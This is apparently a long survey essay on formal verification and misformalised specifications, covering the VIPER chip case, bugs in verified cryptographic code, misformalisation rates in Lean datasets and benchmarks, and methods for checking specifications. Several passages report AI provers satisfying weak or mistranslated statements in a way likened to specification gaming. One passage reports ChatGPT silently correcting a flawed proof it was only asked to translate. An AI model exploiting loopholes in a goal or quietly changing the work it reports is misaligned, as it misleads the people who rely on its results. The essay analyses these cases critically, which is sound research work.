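In the 1980s, three researchers at the Royal Signals and Radar Establishment, a British defence laboratory, designed the VIPER microprocessor for uses in which a fault could kill people. They wanted to prove that its detailed circuit design met its specification. MacKenzie, in *Knowing Machines*, describes their chain of four levels: the specification (A), a more detailed description of how the chip carries out each instruction (B), a diagram of its main components (C), and the design in individual logic gates (D).

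In 1986 the laboratory hired the University of Cambridge to check the upper part of this chain by machine. John Cullyer, the team's leader, had taken three weeks to prove the link from A to B with pencil and paper. Avra Cohn at Cambridge took six months to prove it by machine, in more than a million inference steps. She then completed more than seven million steps of a proof linking A to C, but stopped in 1988 with much still to do.

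By then companies were selling the chip and its software, and the technical press was reporting that mathematicians had shown the chip to be free of design faults. Cohn worried that the language of proof gave a false sense of security. Even a complete chain from A to D would have left the gaps that Smith and Fetzer had pointed to, between the designers' intentions and A, and between D and the physical chip. Then Bishop Brock and Warren Hunt, who reviewed VIPER for NASA, accepted only the link from A to B as a formal proof. For the link from C to D, the VIPER team had relied on simulation and checking cases. Brock and Hunt concluded that VIPER had been "intensively simulated and informally checked" but not "formally verified". Cullyer wrote "agreed" repeatedly in the margin of their draft.

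Charter Technologies, a small English company that had licensed VIPER technology from the Ministry of Defence, sued the ministry in January 1991, arguing that the claim that VIPER had been proved correct was a misrepresentation. An Australian maker of railway signals had already threatened action on similar grounds, according to a press report in a message from Windley (1990). Hansard (1991) records that the MP Tam Dalyell asked in Parliament whether the defence secretary would accept full responsibility for any death caused by a design error. The ministry contested the lawsuit, and Charter went into liquidation before a court could hear the case.

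Nobody had found a bug in the chip, and its specification was exact. But the companies had sold it as "proved", and Charter's case depended on what a customer may reasonably take that word to mean. Experts disagreed about this. As MacKenzie notes, some would say that Brock and Hunt's standard is too strict, because mathematicians hardly ever write out a fully formal proof. The lack of proof may not have caused Charter's losses, since many potential customers found VIPER too simple and too slow.

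### Specification bugs in 2026

Bhargavan is the chief research scientist at Cryspen, a company that writes verified cryptographic software. In February 2026, *The strengths and limits of formal verification* (Bhargavan, 2026) reviewed the record of HACL*, a library with 245,000 lines of verified source. Firefox and Linux use parts of it. In nine years, the developers had twice found errors in the specifications. Users had more often found bugs in about 1,800 lines of unverified supporting code. Bhargavan added that nobody had yet found a bug in the verified code of a newer library, libcrux.

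Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in CE Labs’ Verified Code* (2026) reports three bugs in code from Cryspen, which the title calls "CE Labs". Symbolic Software is a persistent critic of Cryspen and later released a rival to one of its libraries, but anyone can check the findings against the source code. Two are specification bugs in Cryspen's code for ML-KEM, a standard method for agreeing on a secret key, meant to resist attacks by quantum computers.

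One is an error in rounding. ML-KEM shortens numbers to d binary digits and later expands them again. To expand x, a program has to round 3329x / 2ᵈ to the nearest whole number, which it does by adding half the divisor before dividing and dropping the remainder:

(3329x + 2ᵈ⁻¹) / 2ᵈ

The specification added 1664 instead of 2ᵈ⁻¹. 1664 is correct for the reverse operation, which divides by 3329, and the author seems to have used it for both. When d is 1, expanding 0 should give 0, but the specification gives 1664 / 2 = 832.

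The program rounded correctly, so it could not meet the wrong definition. Nobody could have completed the proof, and the attempt would have exposed the error. This contradicts Symbolic Software's argument that even a completed proof would only have shown the program correct against the wrong definition. The error remained from August 2024 because the build settings made the verifier accept the link between program and specification without checking it. Bhargavan had written that every change to the company's code must pass verification again. Symbolic Software found that the default settings also skipped some of the slower proofs, and that no automated process in the repository ever enabled them.

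The second specification bug left out a mathematical transformation in one step of the encryption. The program performed the transformation, and the English comment directly above the relevant function included it, but the formal annotation below repeated the specification's mistake. A reader who trusted the annotation over the comment would have been misled. The third finding was a false lemma that any 12-digit binary number fits in a single digit. It was in one of the proofs that the default settings skipped.

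Kobeissi (2026), in *Verification Theatre*, raises the count of vulnerabilities in Cryspen's libraries to 13. Nine were in unverified code, including one that caused decryption failures in the messaging app Signal. The other four were in specifications and proofs. These results are less favourable to verification than those in Fonseca's study, partly because nobody had run the checks.

### Verified code written by AI

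AI agents now write verified programs as well. Ten of them, working autonomously, produced lean-zip, a file-compression program with proofs in Lean. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, a blog post from April 2026, describes an attempt to break lean-zip. The post's author removed the theorems and documentation so that the AI model testing the program would not know it was verified. The model ran the program on more than 105 million inputs and found no memory errors in the application code.

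It did find that a 156-byte file could crash the program if the file listed the size of its contents as several exabytes. No theorems had been proved about the part of the program that reads this stated size. The same file exposed an error in Lean's runtime, the code every Lean program relies on to run. To reserve space for n bytes, the runtime calculated 24 + n. For the largest n that fits in 64 bits, the sum wrapped round to 23, much as Java's addition does, and the program then tried to read an enormous file into 23 bytes of memory.

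The proof checker can also be wrong. seL4's developers thought this very unlikely for their prover, Isabelle, which keeps the code that has to be right very small. Lean also has a small core, called the kernel, but in July 2026 its developers fixed a bug that let a malicious program make the kernel accept a proof of any statement (Lean, 2026). The bug was discovered after someone published a false disproof, produced with AI assistance, of the Collatz conjecture, a famous claim about a simple number sequence. Lean's developers released a fix an hour after receiving a minimal example, according to their account, quoted in skybrian's *postmortem for lean kernel soundness bug 14576*. An independent checker, nanoda, did not have the bug.

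In September, Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) showed what can go wrong when a proof relies on more than Lean's kernel. Lean's logical definition of one text function and its compiled version gave different answers for an extremely large input. A proof that used both could derive a contradiction, from which any statement follows, including Fermat's theorem. This worked only with an option that trusts the compiler, and Lean lists that option among a proof's assumptions on request.

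### What people still have to judge

Verification does remove a large class of errors. A proof that seL4's code behaves as specified also rules out buffer overflows, memory leaks and several other faults common in C programs. Verifying one program can also expose flaws in others. *High Assurance Post Quantum Cryptography* reports that Bhargavan's team came across KyberSlash, a flaw that leaks secrets through the time a division takes, while verifying its own code. Other widely used libraries had the same flaw.

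The errors that a proof rules out are mostly errors in getting from a specification to a program. People still have to judge whether the specification asks for the right thing, whether it omits something important, and whether its assumptions hold where the program will run. They also have to find out what "verified" means in each case. Andronick points out in *What's verified, what's not, and what does it mean?* that developers use the word for anything from "no division by zero" to a proof covering every possible behaviour.

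AI makes proving software correct much less work, and it increasingly writes the specifications too. *Lean Squad* (Syme 2026) describes a system that reads existing code, chooses what to specify and proves it with almost no human labour. On three projects, it produced more than 1,200 theorems and found real bugs in a drone's autopilot. Somebody who relies on such theorems still has to read them. For example, one of lean-zip's main theorems is that compressing any data smaller than a gigabyte and then decompressing it returns the original. Users would want that, but a program that copied every file unchanged in both directions would also satisfy the theorem without saving any space.

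## How often do formal statements in mathematics say something unintended?

Formal languages ought to work best in mathematics. The specification for a file system or a radar station has to describe disks, users and the sky, and much of the trouble with verified software came from those descriptions. A theorem about prime numbers doesn't have to describe the physical world. Its terms have exact definitions, and experts agree on nearly all of them. Mathlib, the shared library of the proof assistant Lean, already contains many of these definitions in formalised form. Someone who formalises a theorem therefore has almost no grounding to do and only has to translate it. If that translation often fails even in mathematics, vague concepts can't be the cause.

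### Two slips in a textbook theorem

A misformalisation is a formal statement that differs in meaning from the informal statement behind it. The extreme value theorem, from first-year calculus, shows how little it takes. Let K be a nonempty compact set of real numbers (a closed interval, for example) and f a continuous function on K. Then f has a highest value somewhere on K:

there is an x in K such that, for every y in K, f(y) ≤ f(x).

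Suppose someone formalises the theorem that a continuous real-valued function on a nonempty compact set attains its maximum, but leaves out "nonempty". The formal statement is false, because the empty set is compact and any function on it is continuous, but it contains no point at which the function could attain a maximum. Few readers of the English version would mind the omission, because they would assume the set isn't empty.

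Now suppose the person keeps "nonempty" but swaps the two quantifiers, "there is" and "for every":

for every y in K, there is an x in K such that f(y) ≤ f(x).

Here x may depend on y, so one can choose x = y. The statement is therefore true of every function on every set, and Lean would accept its one-line proof under the name "extreme value theorem".

Leaving out "nonempty" is the safer mistake, since anyone who tries to prove the result will get stuck or find the counterexample. Trying to prove the swapped version would not reveal the error. *The Faithfulness Gap* (Mohammad and Sheikh, 2026) is named after this problem, in which a formal statement is grammatical and provable but expresses a different theorem from the one its author intended.

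Lean's own conventions also lead people to make mistakes. Its natural numbers start at 0. Subtraction on them stops at 0, so 2 − 3 = 0, and dividing by 0 gives 0. These rules ensure that every expression has a value, and they cause no trouble for someone who remembers them. One contributor to a Lean collection wanted to define polynomials whose coefficients are all odd, and required every coefficient to be odd. But in Mathlib a polynomial has a coefficient for every power of x, and those above its degree are 0, which is even, so no polynomial satisfied the definition.

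### Counting the mistakes

That definition came from Formal Conjectures, an open collection of research problems in Lean that researchers at Google DeepMind released in May 2025. *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (Browning, Ledvinka and colleagues, 2026) reports that on 2 October 2026 the collection held 3,604 formalised statements, and its maintainers had merged 511 fixes for misformalisations.

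Dividing one number by the other gives 14%, but this is not an error rate. A single statement can need several fixes. Firsching, Lezeau and colleagues (2026) point to four separate corrections for Erdős problem 128 in *Formal Conjectures*, their own account of the collection. The fixes also include only the mistakes that people found. And the totals depend on what one counts. Firsching and colleagues count 291 corrected misformalisations and 7,559 statements, about 2,750 of which are small tests and supporting facts. Those figures would give less than 4% for the same collection in the same autumn.

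Firsching and colleagues randomly sampled 100 statements not marked as open problems and later audited them all. At least 14 were unfaithful to their sources. Seven of these had shifted slightly in meaning but were no easier to prove, four were impossible to prove as written, and three were weaker than the original claim. The sample included 43 tests and supporting facts, so it doesn't establish how often formal statements of research problems are unfaithful.

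Firsching and colleagues sorted the 291 corrected cases by cause and found that in 252 of them, or 87%, the English was accurate and explicit. The person formalising had misplaced a bracket, dropped a stated condition, or forgotten one of Lean's conventions. Only 23 cases came from conventions that the source left unstated, and 16 from errors in the source. Vague English therefore caused few of the known mistakes. The true proportions may differ, because misplaced brackets are easier to notice than misunderstood conventions.

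Careful experts make these mistakes too. Browning and colleagues spent ten months writing Lean statements by hand for the main theorems of 50 papers from the *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the top journals in pure mathematics. Mathematicians experienced in Lean reviewed every statement in depth, and the team then ran several AI audits on each, using Claude Fable 5 and GPT 5.6 Sol Ultra. The audits found no significant problem with 32 of the papers. For 11, they found mistakes in the formalisation that the human reviewers had missed. In the remaining 7, the published theorem was false as stated because the paper had omitted a necessary assumption.

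So 22% of the statements were still wrong after expert review, even though most of the 50 were easy to formalize. The team had graded all 207 of the journal's papers from the period by how hard their theorems would be to state in Lean, and 36 of the 50 came from the easiest grade, for which Mathlib already had every definition. The team corrected the mistakes before releasing the dataset and has heard of no others since. By October, outside groups had submitted accepted proofs of 40 of the 50 theorems. These proofs show that the 40 formal statements are true, but not that they match the theorems in the papers, since a statement with swapped quantifiers could also be provable.

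### Benchmarks with the wrong questions

miniF2F, one of the best-known benchmarks for AI provers, is a set of 488 formal problems drawn mostly from competitions. In *miniF2F-Lean Revisited*, Ospanov, Farnia and Yousefzadeh (2025) found that the formal and informal versions of more than half the problems did not match. They corrected over 300 Lean statements, 16 of which were unprovable. Many of the other errors made a problem easier. For instance, a competition might ask contestants to find a number, while the Lean version gave the number and required only a proof that it was correct.

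These differences distorted the reported results. Developers had claimed 97% accuracy for the best AI translator from English into Lean and about 70% for the best prover. Ospanov and colleagues ran translators and provers together and compared each proved theorem with the original English problem. The best combination succeeded on about 36% of the problems, and on about 70% after they repaired the benchmark. The 97% figure was also too high, because another AI model had judged the translations. Human reviewers accepted about 66% of them.

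In *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026) ran automatic checks on 13 versions of five benchmarks. The checks raised 4,833 flags, and for 398 of these a machine could certify the defect, for example by producing a counterexample. These counts don't give an error rate, because several of the versions are copies of one another and half of the certified defects were unsound axioms in a single benchmark. The researchers then repaired 20 problems with certified defects and tried two provers on the original and repaired problems. Neither prover solved any of the originals, but one solved three of the repaired problems and the other solved two. Misformalisations can therefore lower a prover's score by making problems impossible, as well as raise it by making them trivial.

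Auditors also make mistakes. Ammanamanchi and colleagues' first example of a missing condition is a textbook exercise on linear maps, whose Lean version omits the requirement that the space be finite-dimensional. They write that the theorem needs this requirement, but it also holds in infinite dimensions by the axiom of choice, which is among Lean's standard axioms. The Lean statement differs from the exercise, but it is true and more general.

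### What a strong prover does with a weak statement

The smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture is, roughly, that a smooth four-dimensional manifold with the same general shape as a sphere must be a sphere. A manifold is a space that looks like ordinary space close up. Mathematicians normally also assume that it is Hausdorff, which means that any two of its points have neighbourhoods that don't overlap. A line with two copies of the point 0 is not Hausdorff, because every neighbourhood of one zero overlaps every neighbourhood of the other. The version in Formal Conjectures left out the Hausdorff condition, so it also covered spaces that nobody working on the conjecture has in mind, some of which are counterexamples.

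Moalla, Rammal and colleagues (2026) report in *h1* that their system found a short disproof of a Lean statement of the Poincaré conjecture, which showed them that the statement was misformalised. The system lets an AI model keep working on a Lean proof until it succeeds or the money runs out. It exposed several other misformalisations in the same way. Someone who read only the theorem's name and saw that Lean had accepted the disproof would have concluded that an AI had refuted the Poincaré conjecture.

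When a question asks for an answer, a solver can also exploit it by restating the question. If the task is to find the smallest n with some property and prove it correct, the solver can answer "the smallest n with that property". The proof is then immediate, and Lean accepts it. Firsching and colleagues concede that Lean cannot check whether an answer is mathematically meaningful. Moalla and colleagues rewrote some questions of this kind and excluded others.

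The best-known case is Erdős problem 124, one of hundreds of problems left by the mathematician Paul Erdős. It asks, roughly, which whole numbers are sums of distinct powers of certain given numbers. In November 2025, Harmonic's AI prover, Aristotle, proved the Lean statement from Formal Conjectures without human help. In the discussion thread *Erdos 124 AI Solution* (Nguyễn, 2025), the mathematician Kevin Buzzard asked for someone who knew the problem to confirm the statement "before everyone goes crazy".

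Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that catalogues Erdős's problems, replied that the proof was correct and that Erdős had asked the question. But Erdős had posed two versions, and Aristotle had solved the easier one, which appeared in two fairly obscure problem collections in 1997. Aristotle's proof did not seem to help with the harder version, which came from a 1996 paper Erdős wrote with three co-authors. Bloom said the solved version was about as hard as a competition problem, and doubted that anyone had thought seriously about it before.

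Accounts of what went wrong differ. Ammanamanchi and colleagues call the case a misformalisation, in which Aristotle exploited a weaker formulation than Erdős intended. Firsching and colleagues report almost the opposite, that the Lean statement had an unintended extra hypothesis, which Aristotle's proof turned out not to need. Bloom says the proof settled a question that Erdős had published, but speculated that Erdős might have meant the harder problem and miswritten it. So any missing condition may already have been missing from the English text in 1997, long before anyone translated the problem into Lean.

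A colleague who found a very short solution to a thirty-year-old problem would probably ask whether the problem had been stated as intended, but Aristotle's task was to prove the statement it was given. The result resembles specification gaming, in which a system satisfies a goal as written but defeats its purpose, although Aristotle did exactly what its users had asked.

A prover's success is most likely to come from a mistranslated statement when genuine successes are rare. Suppose, as an invented example, that a collection contains 1,000 open problems and that translation errors have made 50 of them easy. A prover that settles 40 of these and 10 of the other 950 has 50 successes, but 40 of them are on problems that nobody meant to pose. A stronger prover might settle all 50 easy ones and 200 of the others. Most of its successes would be genuine, even though it settled more of the mistranslated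 problems. In practice, when Firsching and colleagues inspect the proofs and disproofs that AI provers find in their collection, they mostly discover misformalisations. A weak prover doesn't reveal which statements are faulty, because it fails on faulty and sound ones alike.

### The dispute over OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. In 2026 OpenAI proved that a smooth three-dimensional flow under an external force can "blow up", or become infinite in a finite time, which settled one of the Clay Mathematics Institute's Millennium Prize Problems. OpenAI published a paper in English and a proof in Lean. For the main theorem, it used the statement already in Formal Conjectures and changed only notation and packaging. This was a sensible precaution, because the statement was written before there was a proof, so the people who wrote it had no reason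 to fit its meaning to one.

Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) nevertheless argue in *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation* that the Lean proof does not guarantee that the English proof is right, because Lean checked a different argument. They accept that the theorem is correct and take no position on whether the English proof contains an error.

They give two examples, both from intermediate steps. Lemma 8.6 concerns an equation Nφ = F on a two-dimensional surface that repeats in both directions, where N is a derivative along a fixed line. The lemma bounds the size of the solution φ. Write ‖F‖ₘ for the largest value that F or any of its derivatives up to order m reaches. The two versions are then:

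- English paper: ‖φ‖ₘ ≤ C‖F‖ₘ₊₄
- Lean: ‖φ‖ₘ ≤ C′‖F‖ₘ₊₅

The Lean bound is weaker than the paper's because it uses five extra derivatives of F instead of four. In the other example, a bound on the effect of pressure, the Lean version involves an additional quantity, and its proof differs substantially from the paper's.

The four-derivative bound is easy to check by hand. The usual method splits F into waves, labelled by points k on a two-dimensional grid. If F has m + 4 bounded derivatives, the wave at k has size at most a constant divided by |k|ᵐ⁺⁴. Solving the equation lowers this exponent by 1, and taking m derivatives lowers it by m, which leaves (m + 4) − 1 − m = 3. The sum of 1/|k|³ over a two-dimensional grid is finite because 3 is greater than 2, so four derivatives are enough. The Lean proof uses a sum with the power 4 instead, so it needs one more derivative. This weaker bound was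 enough for the Lean proof of the main theorem because F is smooth, which means it has derivatives of every order.

Because of this mismatch, a reader can't cite the Lean proof as a check of Lemma 8.6 as printed, but it doesn't suggest that anything in the paper is false. OpenAI described its Lean files as formalising "the results presented in" the paper, and "results" could include the lemmas or mean only the main theorems.

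Bastounis and colleagues gave ChatGPT a faulty proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x ≥ −1. The proof wrongly factored the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)². When they asked for the same argument in Lean, the model returned a valid proof that used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1). It had in effect corrected the argument it was asked to translate. A user who wanted to know whether the theorem was true would get the right answer, but one who wanted to know whether the written proof was sound could easily be misled.

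Bastounis and colleagues also claim, much more generally, that no AI system can resolve every ambiguity in mathematical writing. Their example is an imaginary textbook with an infinite list of polynomial equations. For a chosen equation, the author defines n as the smallest natural number for which the equation has no solution in natural numbers, sets r = 1/(n + 1), and remarks that (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1. The remark is trivial if n exists and meaningless if it does not. Results that grew out of Hilbert's tenth problem show that no algorithm can decide whether n exists for every equation in the list, even with an imaginary device that determines whether any program will stop. Lean accepts a careless translation of the remark, because Mathlib's "smallest element" function returns 0 for an empty set.

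We can infer little from the theorem about how often translation fails in practice. It rules out a method that works for every entry in an infinite list, but it doesn't imply that any particular entry is hard. Similarly, no algorithm can decide for every program whether it stops, yet students routinely prove that a sorting program does. A human translator would face the same limit, unless people can solve problems that no algorithm can.

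The example also may not be ambiguous. The author plainly means the smallest n, though perhaps nobody knows whether one exists. A careful translator doesn't have to find out. They can write "n exists" into the formal text as a condition that someone still has to prove, which leaves the question open, as the author did. None of the misplaced brackets and forgotten zeros in Formal Conjectures had anything to do with uncomputable problems.

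Bastounis and colleagues have better evidence about what happens in practice. They discuss Meta's announcement in the spring of 2026 that it had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into Lean, with 45,000 verified declarations. Other AI systems had done most of the checking for faithfulness. Jack McCarthy, a Lean user, looked at one book for which Meta reported formalising 56% of the target statements. He could not find a single formalised statement without a fatal error, although Lean had accepted all the code.

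### What formalising found in published papers

Formalising also exposes mistakes in the informal originals. The seven *Annals* papers with missing assumptions had all passed peer review, and some are by very well-known mathematicians. A theorem by Manjul Bhargava about random polynomials of degree n is false as stated for n = 2. A paper by Timothy Gowers, Ben Green, Freddie Manners and Terence Tao omits the assumption that a certain set is nonempty, as in the extreme value example. Another theorem, about Lorentzian polynomials, fails when there are no variables.

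Browning and colleagues describe essentially all of these slips as trivial. Specialists would have read the statements charitably and supplied the missing words without noticing, which explains how the papers got through review. Lean doesn't fill in missing conditions, so once somebody has formalised the theorem, the condition is stated explicitly for readers who aren't specialists and for software that might apply the theorem to an empty set.

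Sometimes trying to formalise a problem improves its original wording. Erdős problem 978 asked whether a polynomial f of degree k takes infinitely many values that are not divisible by the (k − 2)th power of any prime. After several attempts to formalise it, the Erdős problems website added three conditions, including that k is greater than 3 and is not a power of two. Firsching and colleagues report that the website's maintainer now regularly clarifies problems in response to their work.

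Browning and colleagues could not use Lean to determine what the missing words should be. One *Annals* paper defined a constant as the "least real number" in a set that has no lower bound. They decided that the author meant "greatest", partly because he had defined the same constant that way elsewhere. In papers on differential equations, "solution" can mean a function that satisfies the equation at every point or one that satisfies it in one of several weaker senses, and the text doesn't always make clear which. When the team couldn't work out what a theorem was supposed to mean, they wrote to its authors.

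## How can anyone check that a specification says what its author meant?

Most people who check a specification start by reading it, and supporters of formal methods often claim that formal specifications are easy to interpret. *STL* (Siu, Leahy and Mann, 2023) examined 25 papers that made this claim about temporal logic and found that none had tested it on other people.

### Reading a specification

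Siu and colleagues at MIT Lincoln Laboratory tested whether 62 adults could check specifications by reading them. Most came from the general public, and some belonged to research groups in formal methods. Each participant saw maps of a capture-the-flag game on a grid. Each map came with a specification of the blue team's moves in signal temporal logic, which adds measurements and time limits to "always" and "eventually". To win, blue had to fetch the flag, bring it home and avoid the red players, who never moved. Participants had to decide whether every plan that satisfied the specification would win, whether some would lose, or whether no plan could satisfy it.

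On average, they answered 45% of the questions correctly, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Someone guessing at random among the three possible answers would have scored about 33%. But half the specifications were valid, so someone who answered "valid" every time would have scored about 50%.

People who knew formal methods did somewhat better, although their scores varied a lot. The 13 who rated themselves familiar with the subject were very confident, and about equally so whether they were right or wrong, which was a bigger problem. The notation doesn't seem to have been the main obstacle. Participants saw specifications as formulas, indented English and decision trees. They preferred the English, but it did not make them significantly more accurate.

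Participants usually recognised a valid specification, but most of their errors were in accepting invalid ones, and they usually accepted a specification that allowed blue to lose. The researchers suspect people looked for a winning plan and stopped once they found one. For example, if a specification requires blue to avoid red and reach the flag within 20 steps, a reader can easily picture blue then carrying the flag home. But the specification also permits blue to stand beside the flag until the game ends.

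In *STL*, a follow-up from the same laboratory, Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024) tried to make people search harder, using a similar game with 55 participants. Two groups had to draw three winning routes that obeyed the specification before answering "valid", or one losing route before answering "invalid". One of these groups also had software that checked whether a route obeyed the specification. A control group answered without having to draw routes. Overall accuracy was 65%, with a standard deviation of 15 points, but this time there were only two possible answers, so guessing would give 50%. The control group scored 62%, and the groups that drew routes scored 66% and 67%. These differences were not significant, although drawing the routes roughly doubled the time people took.

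The question was whether the specification rules out losing, and finding three winning routes shows only that it permits winning. One participant described imagining that the robot was "suicidal" and trying to get caught, which is much closer to what the task requires. Hurley and colleagues suggest that lawyers or forensic accountants, who are trained to find cases that satisfy a rule but defeat its purpose, might do better than experts in logic.

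Both experiments used an artificial game, and most participants had only just learned the notation. Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022), in *Little Tricky Logic*, studied people with more training. They started the work after attending a talk where a roboticist made a mistake while introducing linear temporal logic, the basic form without measurements, and nobody in the audience pointed it out. They asked two classes of logic students and 29 researchers to translate short statements, mostly about coloured lights. The students got 47% of the translations from English into logic wrong, and the researchers 28%. Both groups did better translating from logic into English, with error rates of about 23% and 15%.

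Many of the mistakes came from reading formulas as if they were ordinary English:

- "If the red light is on, it is on three steps later" sounds like a standing rule. Without "always" in front, the formula applies only to the first moment.
- "Red until blue" requires the blue light to come on at some point. About half of one class overlooked this.
- People often take "eventually" to mean the first time something happens, but it can refer to any time.

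Four of the researchers made the last mistake. They had to express "the red light is on in exactly one state", and wrote the equivalent of "eventually, the red light is on and from the next moment it is always off". That allows the light to flash on and off many times before it goes off permanently. A correct version starts with "the red light is off until", so the rest of the formula must apply to the first time the light is on.

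### Asking about one case at a time

Lahiri uses the term intent formalisation for turning what a user wants into statements that software can check. He doesn't think users always need a complete specification. The simplest kind of statement is a single test, such as "for this input, return that output". Assertions are the next level up, and the computer checks them whenever the program runs. Logical conditions go further by covering every input, but they need a verifier. The most complete specifications are written in special-purpose languages, and software can generate the program from them. A system called 3DGen used such a language to turn English descriptions of 20 network formats into verified programs for reading them.

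TiCoder lets users check a program's behaviour with little effort, by answering questions about tests. *LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation* (Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a request for a function that recognises "sequences of lowercase letters joined with an underscore". It is unclear whether aa_bb_cc should count. An AI model writes several candidate programs and several tests, and TiCoder runs every test on every program. It then picks the test that divides the programs most evenly and asks the user whether the expected result is right. In this example, it might ask whether aa_bb_cc should be accepted. If the user says no, TiCoder discards the programs that accept it. When each question splits the remaining programs in half, five answers are enough to pick out one program from 32.

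Fakhoury and colleagues tried this with 15 programmers, nine of them from academia. In each task, they had to pick the correct program from five suggestions or say that none was correct. They succeeded 40% of the time without TiCoder, and 84% of the time when they used it and first judged two proposed tests as pass or fail. Part of the gain presumably came from having fewer programs to read, because a user who judged the tests correctly had only three or four left.

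In another version, the programmers had to supply the expected output. They succeeded 64% of the time, which was not significantly better than without TiCoder. One task was to find the smallest number missing from a sorted list, counting from 0. For the list [1, 2, 4, 6] the answer is 0. Everyone who saw 0 as the proposed answer accepted it, but half of those who had to write an answer wrote 3. Fakhoury and colleagues point out that people might also have accepted 3 if TiCoder had proposed it. A wrong answer makes TiCoder throw away the correct program.

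### Checking that wrong answers fail

A specification can pass every test of this kind and still be too weak, because a condition that is always true accepts all the right outputs. It also has to reject wrong ones. Lahiri (2024), in *Evaluating LLM-driven User-Intent Formalization for Verification-Aware Languages*, therefore takes a test with a known correct output, changes the output slightly, and checks whether the specification rejects the result. This is a form of mutation testing, and the score is

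completeness = wrong outputs rejected / wrong outputs tried.

The "common elements" specification that expert reviewers had labelled "strong" shows how this works. For two lists A and B, it required that the result contain no repeats and that

for every x, if x is in the result, then x is in A and x is in B.

If A = [3, 4, 5, 6] and B = [5, 7, 4, 10], the right answer, [4, 5], satisfies the specification. The wrong answer [6] fails because 6 isn't in B. But [4] passes, since 4 is in both lists and nothing requires the result to include 5. The empty list also passes because it has no elements to check. The specification only requires each element of the result to be in both lists. Replacing "if" with "if and only if" also requires every element that is in both lists to be in the result, so [4], [5] and the empty list all fail.

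The original specification scored 0.6. Lahiri ran the same check on 64 specifications, and the scores mostly agreed with the reviewers' labels. He found at least two more specifications that reviewers had wrongly called strong. One was for the largest difference between any two numbers in a list, but it only required the result to be at least as large as every difference, so an answer of one million would usually pass. He also found "strong" specifications that rejected the supposedly correct output because the tests themselves were wrong. Someone had miscopied them, and one gave the cube of 5 as 25.

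The score depends on which wrong outputs the software tries. If it had tried only [6], the "common elements" specification would have looked perfect. The software may also treat an acceptable output as wrong, such as [5, 4] for a user who doesn't care about the order.

### Finding bugs in the specifications of verified systems

In *IronSpec*, Goldweber, Yu and colleagues applied related methods to six real systems that already had Dafny specifications. They found ten specification bugs, with at least one in each system, and the systems' authors confirmed all ten.

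A simple automatic check found five of them by looking at which inputs and outputs a specification mentions. It would catch the first attempt to specify a sort, which required the output to be in order but never referred to the input. In an encryption library from Amazon Web Services, the check flagged parts of the output that the specification left open. A program that returned a single zero byte for every message would have satisfied the specification. The library's code appeared to be correct, but someone could have replaced it with incorrect code without the proof failing.

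Another method is to write small proofs about particular cases, much as a programmer writes tests. If the tester can't prove that the specification rejects an output it should reject, they try to prove that it accepts the output. If that proof succeeds, the specification doesn't say what the tester thought it did. This method exposed three bugs in a specification of QBFT, a protocol that keeps blockchain computers in agreement even if some of them are hostile. The specification's model of a hostile computer wrongly stopped it from reusing some signatures it had received. The model also allowed too much, for example by letting a hostile computer use honest computers' signatures that it had never received. These errors cancelled each other out, so the safety proof succeeded. When the researchers removed the restriction on reusing signatures, the proof failed.

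IronSpec can also mutate the specification. It makes one small change, such as replacing ≤ with <, and discards the result if it is no stricter than the original. If the program's proof still succeeds with the stricter version, the program does something that the original specification doesn't require. A person then has to decide whether the specification should require it. For example, if a sorting program's proof still succeeds with <, its output never contains repeated values, which would be alarming because people usually expect a sort to keep repeats.

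The researchers found the other two bugs with this method. One was in the specification of a verified file server. A server that always returned an error would have satisfied that specification, and the developers already knew about the bug. The other was in a 22-line predicate. The researchers looked only at the difference between the original and the stricter version, so they had to judge only one clause.

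Goldweber and colleagues count 13 of their 61 surviving mutations as false alarms, meaning that the difference was intended. All 13 were among the 25 mutations from real systems, while the other 36 came from small examples with deliberately planted bugs. Some of the false alarms were still useful, because they made the researchers suspicious of QBFT's model of the attacker. But a team that adopts the method should expect to spend time on differences that turn out not to matter. The researchers spent most of their effort learning enough about each system to interpret the results.

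### Conditions that never apply

The empty list satisfied the "common elements" condition because there was nothing in it to check. Engineers call this passing vacuously. The requirement "always, if a passenger calls the lift, it eventually comes" passes vacuously if the call button isn't connected, because nobody can call the lift.

*Robust Vacuity for Branching Temporal Logic* (2010) quotes researchers at IBM's laboratory in Haifa, who found that "typically 20% of specifications pass vacuously" when engineers first verify a new hardware design. The researchers added that these passes always pointed to a real problem in the design, the specification or the model of the environment. The figure comes from one company's first attempts at verification, so it doesn't show how many vacuous specifications remain in finished products.

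To detect the problem, software replaces part of the formula and checks whether the result changes. In the lift example, it can replace "it eventually comes" with a statement that is always false. The design can then pass only if nobody can ever call the lift. Certora's *Checking Specifications*, part of the manual for a tool that verifies blockchain programs, describes a similar check. The tool adds an always-false assertion to the end of each rule. If a rule still passes, its conditions exclude every case. Goldweber and colleagues mention a verified blockchain program in which a partly vacuous specification hid a flaw that allowed double spending.

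A vacuity check takes little effort because nobody has to know what the author wanted in order to run it, but it misses a lot. For example, if a program returns the correct common elements, the condition on them does apply to something, so the specification doesn't pass vacuously even though it is too weak. A vacuity check on the working program therefore misses this fault, which mutation finds. *A framework for inherent vacuity* describes a version for specifications that have no program yet, which looks for parts that one could simplify without changing what the specification means.

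According to *Bounded Loops* (2026), vacuity checks are now a standard feature of commercial hardware-verification tools, but no equivalent exists for the tests that developers use to decide whether an AI agent has finished a task. Such tests may pass no matter what the agent does.

### Back into English, and audits by AI

Software or a colleague can translate a formula back into English for the author to compare with the original request. This helps if the translation brings out something the author would otherwise miss, but a word-for-word translation often doesn't. Someone who reads "Red is on until green is on" can still think that green may never come on, which is the same mistake they might have made with the formula. The indented English in Siu and colleagues' experiment was also a fairly direct translation, and participants did no better with it.

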